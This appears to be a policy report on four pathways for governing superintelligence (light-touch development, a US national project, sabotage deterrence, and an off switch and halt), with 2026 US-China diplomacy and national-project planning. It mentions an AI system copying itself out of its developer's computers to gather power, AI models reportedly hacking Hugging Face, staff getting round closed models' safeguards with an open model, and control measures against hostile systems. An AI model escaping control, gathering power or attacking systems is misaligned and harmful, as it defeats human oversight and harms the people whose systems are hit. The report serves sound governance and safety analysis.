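# National AI projects racing to superintelligence, and what each pathway means for a global halt

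## Four pathways for advanced AI and what a global halt means

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that far exceeds human experts in every cognitive domain that matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that beats people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is a further step in the same direction. Governments have reason to care who builds it first, because the winner might gain great power over everyone else. They also have reason to fear anyone building it, because nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system does what its makers want. Some policy writers therefore want the United States to win the race, while others want all countries to stop before anyone wins.

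Companies train their most advanced systems, called frontier AI, by running enormous calculations on specialised chips. Compute means both the chips and the calculations. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, which are techniques for getting more capability from the same compute. Most proposals for controlling AI begin with chips, because they come from few suppliers and are hard to hide in large numbers. Weights and algorithmic secrets are far easier to move across borders.

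If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, each generation could speed up the development of the next. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. It might involve only better software running on existing chips, or also the design and manufacture of new chips. A country that went through one well ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all others.

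In this debate, a "lead" is the time a rival would need to match the leader's current AI capabilities. Breakout time, which matters once states have agreed to limits, is the time a state would need to go from permitted AI activity to a dangerous capability after it starts to cheat.

### The scheme and its authors

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sort the world's possible responses to advanced AI into four pathways, with about 400 related research questions. Both work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and they write for their team, not for MIRI as a whole. MIRI began with technical research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and from 2023 moved towards policy and public communication. Barnett and Scher want a halt, which is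 one of the four pathways, and call the other three reckless and dangerous.

Under light-touch development, private companies build frontier AI and the government intervenes little. It may require better security or buy AI for the armed forces, but chief executives and boards still decide what to build. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language digest of the scheme, describes the situation in April 2026 this way. The pathway brings economic benefits quickly, alarms foreign governments less than a state programme would, and needs no decision from anyone. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because they don't expect governments to remain hands-off once AI helps people design new weapons. Some supporters put their hopes in defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technology faster than attackers can exploit AI. Barnett and Scher expect this to fail where attack is much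 easier than defence, and their main example is biological weapons.

A national project is a state-led effort to build superintelligence before foreign rivals do. The state might nationalise companies, partner with them or set up its own laboratory. Barnett and Scher describe an American version, which would keep chips and secrets from rivals, automate AI research and try to turn the result into a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for something close to this in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

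Under sabotage deterrence, states hold back their AI development because rivals threaten to disrupt it, by means ranging from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Barnett and Scher are unsure how likely such a regime is, or how stable it would be.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours the off switch and halt pathway. A halt is a coordinated, enforced worldwide stop to developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting from months to decades. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out a halt, built before anyone decides to use them.

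One pathway can turn into another, and Barnett and Scher draw the possibilities as a rough tree. The tree shows only paths on which people avoid catastrophe at every step, and they say many more connections could be added. From today's light-touch world, a government alarmed by what AI can do might take charge and start a national project. Political leaders and companies might instead go straight to building an off switch, which would probably take months or more. Rivals who feel threatened by private companies or a national project may turn to sabotage if security at the AI projects is weak enough.

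A national project can end in a halt. Its leaders might gain a decisive advantage and use it to shut down every competitor, or they might conclude that their own work is too dangerous and redirect the project towards enforcing a stop. Sabotage deterrence can also lead to a halt. Threats keep the peace only while each side can see what the other is building, so states may admit monitors and dismantle data centres to make the situation more stable. They would then have much of what they need to enforce a halt. Conversely, an AI agreement can decay into mutual threats if one party catches another cheating.

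### How Barnett and Scher rate the pathways

Barnett and Scher compare the pathways by four dangers. Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. They think this would probably lead to human extinction and is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Misuse is catastrophic harm caused by malicious or careless people, for instance with biological weapons. War means a conflict over AI between great powers. Lock-in means a harmful political order or set of values becomes permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

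| Pathway | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch development | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Sabotage deterrence | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own analysis, not measurements. They reasoned mainly from the general description of each pathway and attach no probabilities to "Low", "Mid" or "High".

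Much of the table's case against racing depends on the loss-of-control column, which assumes that alignment is hard and may take decades to solve. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would lower the "High" rating in two rows, which would weaken that case considerably. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this, listing the difficulty of alignment among the assumptions that would change their plans if they proved badly wrong. Adding up the ratings along a row makes little sense because the columns cover harms of different scales. A great-power war might kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors to rebuild, while extinction would leave none.

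The top row seems to describe a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, along with slower benefits from AI and its not being a complete strategy. But the four ratings don't account for that difficulty, and the table has no row for a halt that only half the world observes.

Even advocates of the halt rate it only "Mid" for lock-in, no better than light-touch development or sabotage deterrence. To enforce a long halt, some authority has to control the world's AI chips, and Barnett and Scher say centralised control of compute carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. The single "Mid" rating covers widely different cases, depending on how the halt comes about. MIRI's *Summary* rates the danger higher when a halt follows a national project, because one party then already has an advantage over the rest. It rates the danger as relatively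 low if many countries build the off switch together.

### Off switch, halt and the three stages

A government can support an off switch without supporting a halt. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher saw too little agreement for a halt, so they made the off switch their main request. They argue that people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree that humanity should be able to stop. The monitoring needed for the switch would also help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous models. They also imagine a switch with several settings that could stop one kind of activity or all of them, for a shorter or longer time. A minimal first version might work inside the United States alone. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could have the authority to use it.

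The off switch is more contentious than that suggests. A system that can find and shut down any large AI project gives whoever controls it considerable power, and Barnett and Scher concede that someone might abuse it for authoritarian ends. Timing a halt is also difficult, because a false alarm would be expensive and deciding too late could be fatal.

A halt doesn't always require a switch prepared in advance, because an alarmed national project might impose a halt in a hurry. Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages, however it comes about.

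The first stage deals with an acute danger, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's computers and begins to gather power. The people in charge would have to contain it and then learn lessons that go beyond fixing the one fault. Such an emergency can be a warning shot, an event that makes the world take the danger seriously. The stage is optional, since states could decide to stop before anything goes wrong. MIRI argues that states should not count on a warning, because a calamity might come without one.

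The next option is a short pause of months to years, which would give governments time to negotiate and build verification systems. Who must join depends on how large a lead American developers have. If they are far ahead, the United States could pause alone for a while and negotiate in the meantime, and the sacrifice would show other governments that it was serious. If the lead is small or gone, China has to stop at the same time. MIRI's *Summary* says an international pause would likely be both safer and more politically viable than a domestic one.

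The last stage is a long moratorium, which must be global. Barnett and Scher would have it last as long as safety research requires, and they mention both decades and centuries. Many AI systems could stay in use, including specialised ones for biology and medicine, and the list of permitted activities would grow as scientists came to understand AI better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would likewise stop dangerous advances in capability while keeping current, safe applications available.

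The moratorium would end when people had justified confidence that further development would not bring catastrophe. Barnett and Scher admit that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap to that point. They mostly leave open what should follow, though they suggest a cautious joint scientific project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a project as one possible way out of an agreement. The project's members could balance progress against safety research without fear that a competitor would overtake them. But the project would demand perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded it could become powerful compared with any single member, which would again raise the question of who controls the most advanced AI.

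### Feasible and desirable

It helps to judge a halt's feasibility and desirability separately, starting in both cases from the pathway the world is on. A halt is feasible if states could agree on it, verify it and keep it, and desirable if it would leave people better off than the alternatives.

A pathway that makes a halt more feasible need not make it more desirable. If a national project won a decisive strategic advantage, a halt would be highly feasible because its government could perhaps impose one on everyone else by force, but lock-in also looks most threatening in this case. Under light-touch development, a halt that many countries designed together might be far more attractive, but they would still lack both an agreement and the means to verify it.

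Barnett and Scher mostly assume that a global halt is feasible rather than demonstrate it. They explicitly assume that a long halt can win enough international consensus and be enforced effectively, and they list both assumptions among the main points on which readers may disagree with them. They cite as precedents the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, but grant that neither fits well. AI promises much larger short-term gains than most technologies that states have given up, and the same data centres serve both harmless and dangerous purposes.

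Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical. They compare a voluntary moratorium to earlier arms control dilemmas and call it "more an aspiration than a viable plan". They are criticising a halt that relies on each great power choosing to stand down. Barnett and Scher have in mind a stronger, enforced halt, though someone would still have to agree to the enforcement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to make a more hopeful argument. In its model, a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the expected harm from losing control of superintelligence outweighs the benefits of technological supremacy. The case for cooperation is stronger when the winner would gain less, and when there is some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Whether self-interest favours a halt therefore depends on what governments believe about the risk. Those beliefs also bear on whether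 a halt is desirable, so that question is not fully independent of whether states would agree to one.

### Another way to divide the possibilities

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) divides the options differently, into three strategies. Under Cooperative Development, several developers build AI under regulation and give priority to defensive technology. Under Strategic Advantage, one country or a small coalition sets out to win, much like a national project. A Global Moratorium corresponds roughly to the halt. None of the three corresponds to sabotage deterrence.

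Martin and colleagues examine how the best choice among cooperation, seeking an advantage and a moratorium changes with two unknowns, the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AI transforms society. They grade difficulty from 1, where existing training methods suffice, to 10, where alignment is impossible, and count less than five years as a short time and more than twenty as a long one. They find cooperation most effective when alignment is fairly easy and time is long. Seeking an advantage becomes more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately hard, especially if international cooperation looks unlikely, but they judge this strategy to have the greatest inherent risk. A moratorium may become necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but they consider it the least viable of the three.

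Barnett and Scher's table seems to cover only some of the cases in this analysis, those where alignment is hard and dangerous AI may be only years away. In those cases, the two teams largely agree about what is desirable but differ more about what is feasible. Martin and colleagues also warn that a moratorium could be worse than none if it slows the most careful developers and misses the others, a risk the table does not include.

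The three-way scheme also shows a gap in the four-way one. A country might regulate its AI companies firmly without nationalising them or joining a halt, which fits poorly under "light-touch". Barnett and Scher treat China as a rival that might catch up, steal models or threaten war, but give no pathway to a Chinese national project. They reason that superintelligence would probably escape control whoever built it, so a Chinese victory would be about as bad as an American one. Readers who doubt that superintelligence would escape control will want to know which country is ahead and how its government would use a victory. Barnett and Scher include a joint project of many countries only as a possible step after a halt, although countries could start one without halting first.

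Barnett and Scher expect the four pathways to mix in practice. Private companies might keep their own management while the state guards their laboratories and restricts their exports. The United States and China might each run a national project, threaten to sabotage the other's, and hold talks on monitoring, all in the same year.

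## Telling which pathway the world is on

Governments rarely announce which pathway they are on, so outsiders have to infer it from what states and companies do. Five questions help: who directs frontier development, who pays for it, how secret it is, who may use the best models, and what rival states say and do. Barnett and Scher don't offer this checklist, but most of the answers below follow from their descriptions of the pathways. The answers in the row on money are inferences.

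| Sign | Light-touch development | National project | Sabotage deterrence | Off switch and halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs | Chief executives and boards | Officials, or companies under state direction | Companies or states, staying below a level that rivals tolerate | Regulators and an international body |
| Who pays | Investors and customers | Largely the state | Either | States, mainly for monitoring |
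| Secrecy | Ordinary business secrecy | Military secrecy around weights and methods | Enough to stop terrorists, too little to stop rival spies | Declared data centres, open to inspectors |
| Who may use the best models | Paying customers, or anyone who downloads them | The government and approved partners | Users of models below the tolerated level | Users with a permitted purpose |
| What rivals do | Compete and copy | Start their own projects, steal, threaten | Announce red lines and threaten disruption | Sign limits and accept checks |

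State direction of AI companies is the most informative sign. Barnett and Scher note that a government can seek technological superiority without taking over any laboratory, so a state might steer private companies towards a national goal while paying for very little. Secrecy is the least reliable sign, because a well-hidden national project would look much like light-touch development from outside.

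### Light-touch development as a pathway

A light-touch government might help companies with security, buy AI for the armed forces, and set common safety standards so that companies race one another less. Barnett and Scher thought that in May 2025 there was hardly any of this security help and little to restrain the racing.

Supporters of this pathway hope it will spread power. Davidson and Hadshar, whom Barnett and Scher cite, argue that several competing developers would leave power more evenly distributed than one state project would. Barnett and Scher call the net effect unclear. They accept that power grabs may be less likely with many developers, but they expect AI to produce great economic inequality however many companies build it, and they think a would-be autocrat could still use tools such as extortion.

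In September 2026, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, told the UN Security Council how his company had responded to a cyberattack. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. When his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue concluded that control by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. The episode shows that open access can help defenders, but it also began with an attack by AI models, and attackers can download open models too.

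Computer security gives some support to the hope for defensive technology. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Without any government order, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that defenders had six to twelve months to make repairs before Chinese models caught up. But the episode does little to answer the worry about biological weapons, because nobody can remove a population's vulnerability to a new virus the way a patch removes a software flaw.

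Light-touch development should also cause less alarm abroad. Barnett and Scher write that China has less reason to race or to sabotage American projects as long as the US government gives no open sign that it means to disempower China. By late 2026 that condition looked doubtful. Trump told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. The fact that private companies are doing the work may not much reassure a foreign government that hears this from a president.

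Barnett and Scher expect governments to step in once AI matters for national security, and they give several other reasons why the pathway cannot last. Companies probably won't be able to protect their models from foreign intelligence services before those models become very powerful. Rivals would then steal them, leading to intense competition between American companies and foreign states. Other developers would release capable models openly, and terrorists could get them.

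Barnett and Scher see three ways in which light-touch development might end without catastrophe. In one, an American company builds the decisive AI, and the United States then uses its military lead to press other countries into an agreement. They find a similar scenario in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). This path carries much the same risks of war and loss of control as a national project, but with private managers in charge.

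American developers might instead build defences so good that nobody needs to disempower a rival. The defences would have to arrive quickly and work against every weapon of mass destruction, because threats of retaliation don't deter a suicidal terrorist. Supply chain controls, such as monitoring DNA synthesis, would improve the odds, but they would need far more government involvement than the pathway's name suggests.

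The remaining possibility is an international agreement with verification, such as O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal (2024). The United States and China would watch each other's projects closely and raise their systems' capabilities slowly until they eventually built superintelligence. Such proposals differ from an off switch in emphasis, giving less weight to being able to stop altogether.

States and companies could pursue all three at once. Barnett and Scher object that all three need alignment to be fairly easy. They add that an agreement to ban only misaligned AI is currently impossible, because nobody can reliably distinguish its development from other AI progress. Someone more optimistic about alignment could reasonably consider the verified agreement a good outcome, and better than a halt because AI would continue to bring benefits.

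The claim that the pathway cannot last is a forecast with no date. Private companies remained in charge of frontier development for the nineteen months after Barnett and Scher wrote, but the US government became more involved, for roughly the reason Barnett and Scher gave.

### What the US government has done

Talk of a national project began before the US government took any step towards one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The recommendation was not binding, but it put the idea into an official document.

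President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Department of Energy to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. This gives officials experience of running a state-led AI programme. But the programme's purpose is to speed up science, and the companies that build frontier models kept control of their own work.

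Mythos brought the government closer to frontier AI development. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a shift from a hands-off approach after more powerful models alarmed some federal officials. The order explicitly rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences or permits.

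Parts of the scheme are more intrusive than the word "voluntary" implies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, sets a classified threshold for which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies that test a model also help choose which outside partners receive it first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this influence against companies it dislikes.

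His worry had a recent precedent. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, traces the decision to a disagreement over guardrails in the company's models on classified military systems. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in June. The Pentagon pushed Anthropic out of its supply chain, whereas a government running a national project would presumably want a leading developer inside it. The dispute also showed how much pressure the state can put on a company it does not own.

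The companies had considerable influence over the order too. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, and Trump called off a signing ceremony in May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks each phoned the president just before the ceremony and argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. OpenAI, however, had supported the longer review period. By August the administration had finalised the review framework, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

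Only Congress can require such reviews. As of early December 2026, there were three proposals in Congress to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

The state has acted most forcefully on compute. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Four days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and would penalise those that tried, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to begin with export controls and help with security, before the government takes over any development. Measures like these would fit the early stage of such a project, but they would also fit an ordinary trade and security policy towards a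 rival, so they do not show whether a national project has begun.

### Three summits and a dialogue

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", without saying what these might be. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

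During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments named their talks and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both the dialogue and the channel from the Chinese side, so they are the best documented results of the three meetings.

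Neither government has said publicly what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Bessent suggested that future talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports both his suggestion and Beijing's wish to give the United Nations the central role in governing AI. That same month, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

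During the September visit, Trump told reporters that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, by at least a year in his estimate. The dialogue might help the two governments handle an accident, but the United States has already said it won't limit the development that could cause one.

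The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and its results are harder to establish. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers at one point to "any military decisions" and elsewhere only to major military actions. The narrower wording would allow AI to act without human involvement in smaller operations.

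The talk of minimum guardrails comes from Trump, who told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports these remarks, citing Reuters. On 20 November he announced at the White House that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but again gave no details or date.

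China's account is even vaguer about any agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which is based on Xinhua's report, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is one leader's proposal, and it mentions neither weapons nor joint rules. The safest reading of the Shenzhen meeting is that both presidents spoke in favour of human control and some form of guardrails but published no commitment to either.

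American descriptions of what China has accepted generally need some care. In September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Trump had also claimed before the summit that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi stood next to him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI's development under human control.

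Trump and Xi may agree to further steps on AI at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. The Los Angeles Times article *Trump says he doesn't expect Putin to attend Florida G20 summit* (2026) says Trump expects to meet Xi there, which would be their fourth meeting since May. As of 5 December, neither government had announced an AI agreement for that meeting.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

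The American case for a national project depends heavily on the idea that China is already racing. That could mean that China wants to catch up with American AI, that Chinese companies are aiming at superintelligence, or that the Chinese state is running a project to build it first. People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

China almost certainly wants to catch up. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says this was China's "number-one priority" when the two governments held AI talks at the time. He says the American experts wanted to discuss safety, while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls. The White House has accused Chinese organisations of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in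 September. McGuire worked on the policy he describes and favours a hard line, but the Chinese requests support him on this point.

Some Chinese companies state larger ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which is close to the stated aims of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His statement is no better evidence of a Chinese national project than Sam Altman's speeches are of an American one.

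By contrast, neither China's national AI plan of 2017 nor its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets out a programme to build superintelligence before the United States does. The first set the goal of making China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the second concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Xi has repeatedly stressed human control of AI in his 2026 remarks. In June the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published a commentary, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), which presents AI as a field in which the two countries should work together.

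China's conduct deserves more weight than its official statements, which are easy to make. Its developers have released many of their best models for anyone to download, and in July 2026 Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, presenting it to the developing world as a way to share AI. A state seeking a decisive advantage in secret would be very unlikely to give away its strongest models. But a country that is behind has good commercial and diplomatic reasons to share, and might stop if it caught up.

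Chip purchases are another clue. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American AI chip it could buy under licence, because it was building up its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about becoming independent of American suppliers, which makes more sense in a long competition than in a short race. But Bessent has an interest in making the export policy look successful, and China could still be smuggling chips or renting compute.

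China and its partners also distrust appeals to slow down. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned against using safety as a reason to withhold technology from other countries. Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. To Beijing, a halt proposed by the leading country could look like a way to keep its lead. Trump, in turn, complains that China wants to stop American progress, and anyone who proposes a halt will have to deal with both suspicions.

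Race talk can have effects whether or not it is accurate. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since examined American companies' role in promoting the race story. In the telephone calls of May 2026, three men with large stakes in AI invoked Chinese competition, and the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30. They may have sincerely believed their argument, but it was about relative speed and didn't depend on any Chinese plan to build superintelligence.

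In September, Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which somewhat weakens the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Amodei has also called for a slower pace, both at his company and internationally.

On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI, and at least one of its large companies says it wants superintelligence, but the public record does not show a state-led race to reach it. This conclusion is less certain than a similar one about the United States would be, because Chinese military and party decisions are much harder to observe. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Such a military programme could grow with little public warning.

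### Where things stood in December 2026

Light-touch development best describes the world in December 2026, at least in the United States. Chief executives and boards decide what to build. Private investors supply most of the money, and in June Anthropic took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Companies sell access to frontier models, though they sometimes delay releasing the most dangerous ones. The government's pre-release reviews remain voluntary.

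The signs on secrecy and access have changed the most. An intelligence agency sets a classified threshold for frontier models, officials help decide who gets access to those models first, and the state restricts who may buy or rent the chips. Some of this looks like a regulated private industry, which the four-way scheme leaves out. Trump talks of winning the AI race, which resembles the aim of a national project, but he has not put the government in charge of the AI laboratories.

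There is less evidence that the world is on either of the other two pathways. The chip controls are meant to slow China but don't threaten to disable its data centres, and neither president used the summits to announce the kind of red lines that deterrence by sabotage needs. The dialogue and the incident channel could one day become part of an off switch, but so far they involve no inspections or limits on training. A few politicians want a halt now, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

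This classification is least certain where the evidence is secret. Officials could already be planning a national project, and because the NSA's work is classified, outsiders couldn't tell a modest testing scheme from the beginnings of state direction. A law or order making government approval compulsory would be strong evidence of a change, as would state funding for a frontier training run whose results the government then keeps for itself. An alarming new model could bring either about quickly. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and by mid-May the White House, which had resisted AI regulation for more than a year, had a 90-day review ready for the president to sign.

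## How a national superintelligence project would run and where it could fail

The chip controls and security reviews of 2026 would give an American national project a foundation if the government decided to start one. The rest has to be forecast, because no state has openly tried to build superintelligence. The fullest forecast is in two chapters of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the plan, describe much the same one and add the practical questions its managers would face.

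### From export controls to an intelligence explosion

The project's first job would be to protect the American lead by keeping chips, weights and algorithmic secrets away from rivals. Barnett and Scher also mention restricting the open release of models, requiring staff to report foreign travel, and letting more AI researchers immigrate.

Security may be the hardest part. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could steal the laboratories' secrets almost at will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which only level five stops a determined, well-funded state. They put AI companies at level two or three and don't expect a few months of quick fixes to raise them to four or five. Securing the hardware would take longer still. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that China could use existing supply chains to plant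 tools for spying or sabotage inside American data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

The government would then have to bring in the companies, which own the models and employ most of the people able to build them. It could nationalise them, partner with them or favour a single firm. It may not need to own them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and services. A president who used the Act to take over the available compute might prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. During the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Act.

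Aschenbrenner expects a smoother arrangement, like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government would form a joint venture, the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that even this would involve private companies to an unusual degree for a weapon of mass destruction, since no American company may possess an assembled nuclear weapon. Favouring one firm would be simpler than a merger, but the firms left out would keep their staff and ambitions, so the government would have to restrain them or accept a domestic race.

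Barnett and Scher compare the project with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about half a percent of GDP in its peak years. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would be about $150 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's plan includes a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which alone would cost almost seven years of spending at that rate. The two precedents show that the United States can mobilise for a technical goal, but they probably understate the cost of this one.

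A government can also be slow to start. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the AI project to start late and clumsily too.

Once it had the people and the chips, the project would use AI systems as AI researchers and try to set off an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million of these automated researchers making a decade's progress in a year. He expected this to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030. Barnett and Scher suggest preparing well-defined safety projects for the automated researchers in advance, since human experts would have little time by then.

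They also describe a safety plan in stages. Developers would first rely on their systems being too weak to do serious harm, then on controls that work even against a hostile system. Later they would need evidence that the system's goals were benign, and they would defer to its judgement only at the end. Barnett and Scher suspect that nobody understands AI well enough to write and follow such a plan in the near future.

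The project would then have to turn its models into power over other states, perhaps through hacking, drone swarms or missile defence. Barnett and Scher oppose this aim, but they advise those pursuing it that targeting one specific strategic capability may be much safer than building superintelligence and hoping it invents something decisive, because less intelligent systems carry less risk of misalignment. The winner might not need to attack anyone if it could demonstrate its strength and make believable promises of restraint.

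### Why build it first, and what the winner would offer

Supporters of the project assume that somebody will build superintelligence soon and then dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. A dictator who won the race could rule permanently, because robotic soldiers and police would never mutiny.

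Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would improve safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems were trustworthy. A two-month lead would be too short for that. He thinks a treaty would be too fragile to provide the same time. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything, and each side would fear that the other was about to try.

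These are serious arguments both for a project and against a halt. But the safety argument depends on the United States having a long lead, and starting a project does not guarantee one. If the lead is short, Aschenbrenner expects both countries to race without restraint. He is also not confident that a government would handle an intelligence explosion competently, though he is confident that private companies would handle it worse.

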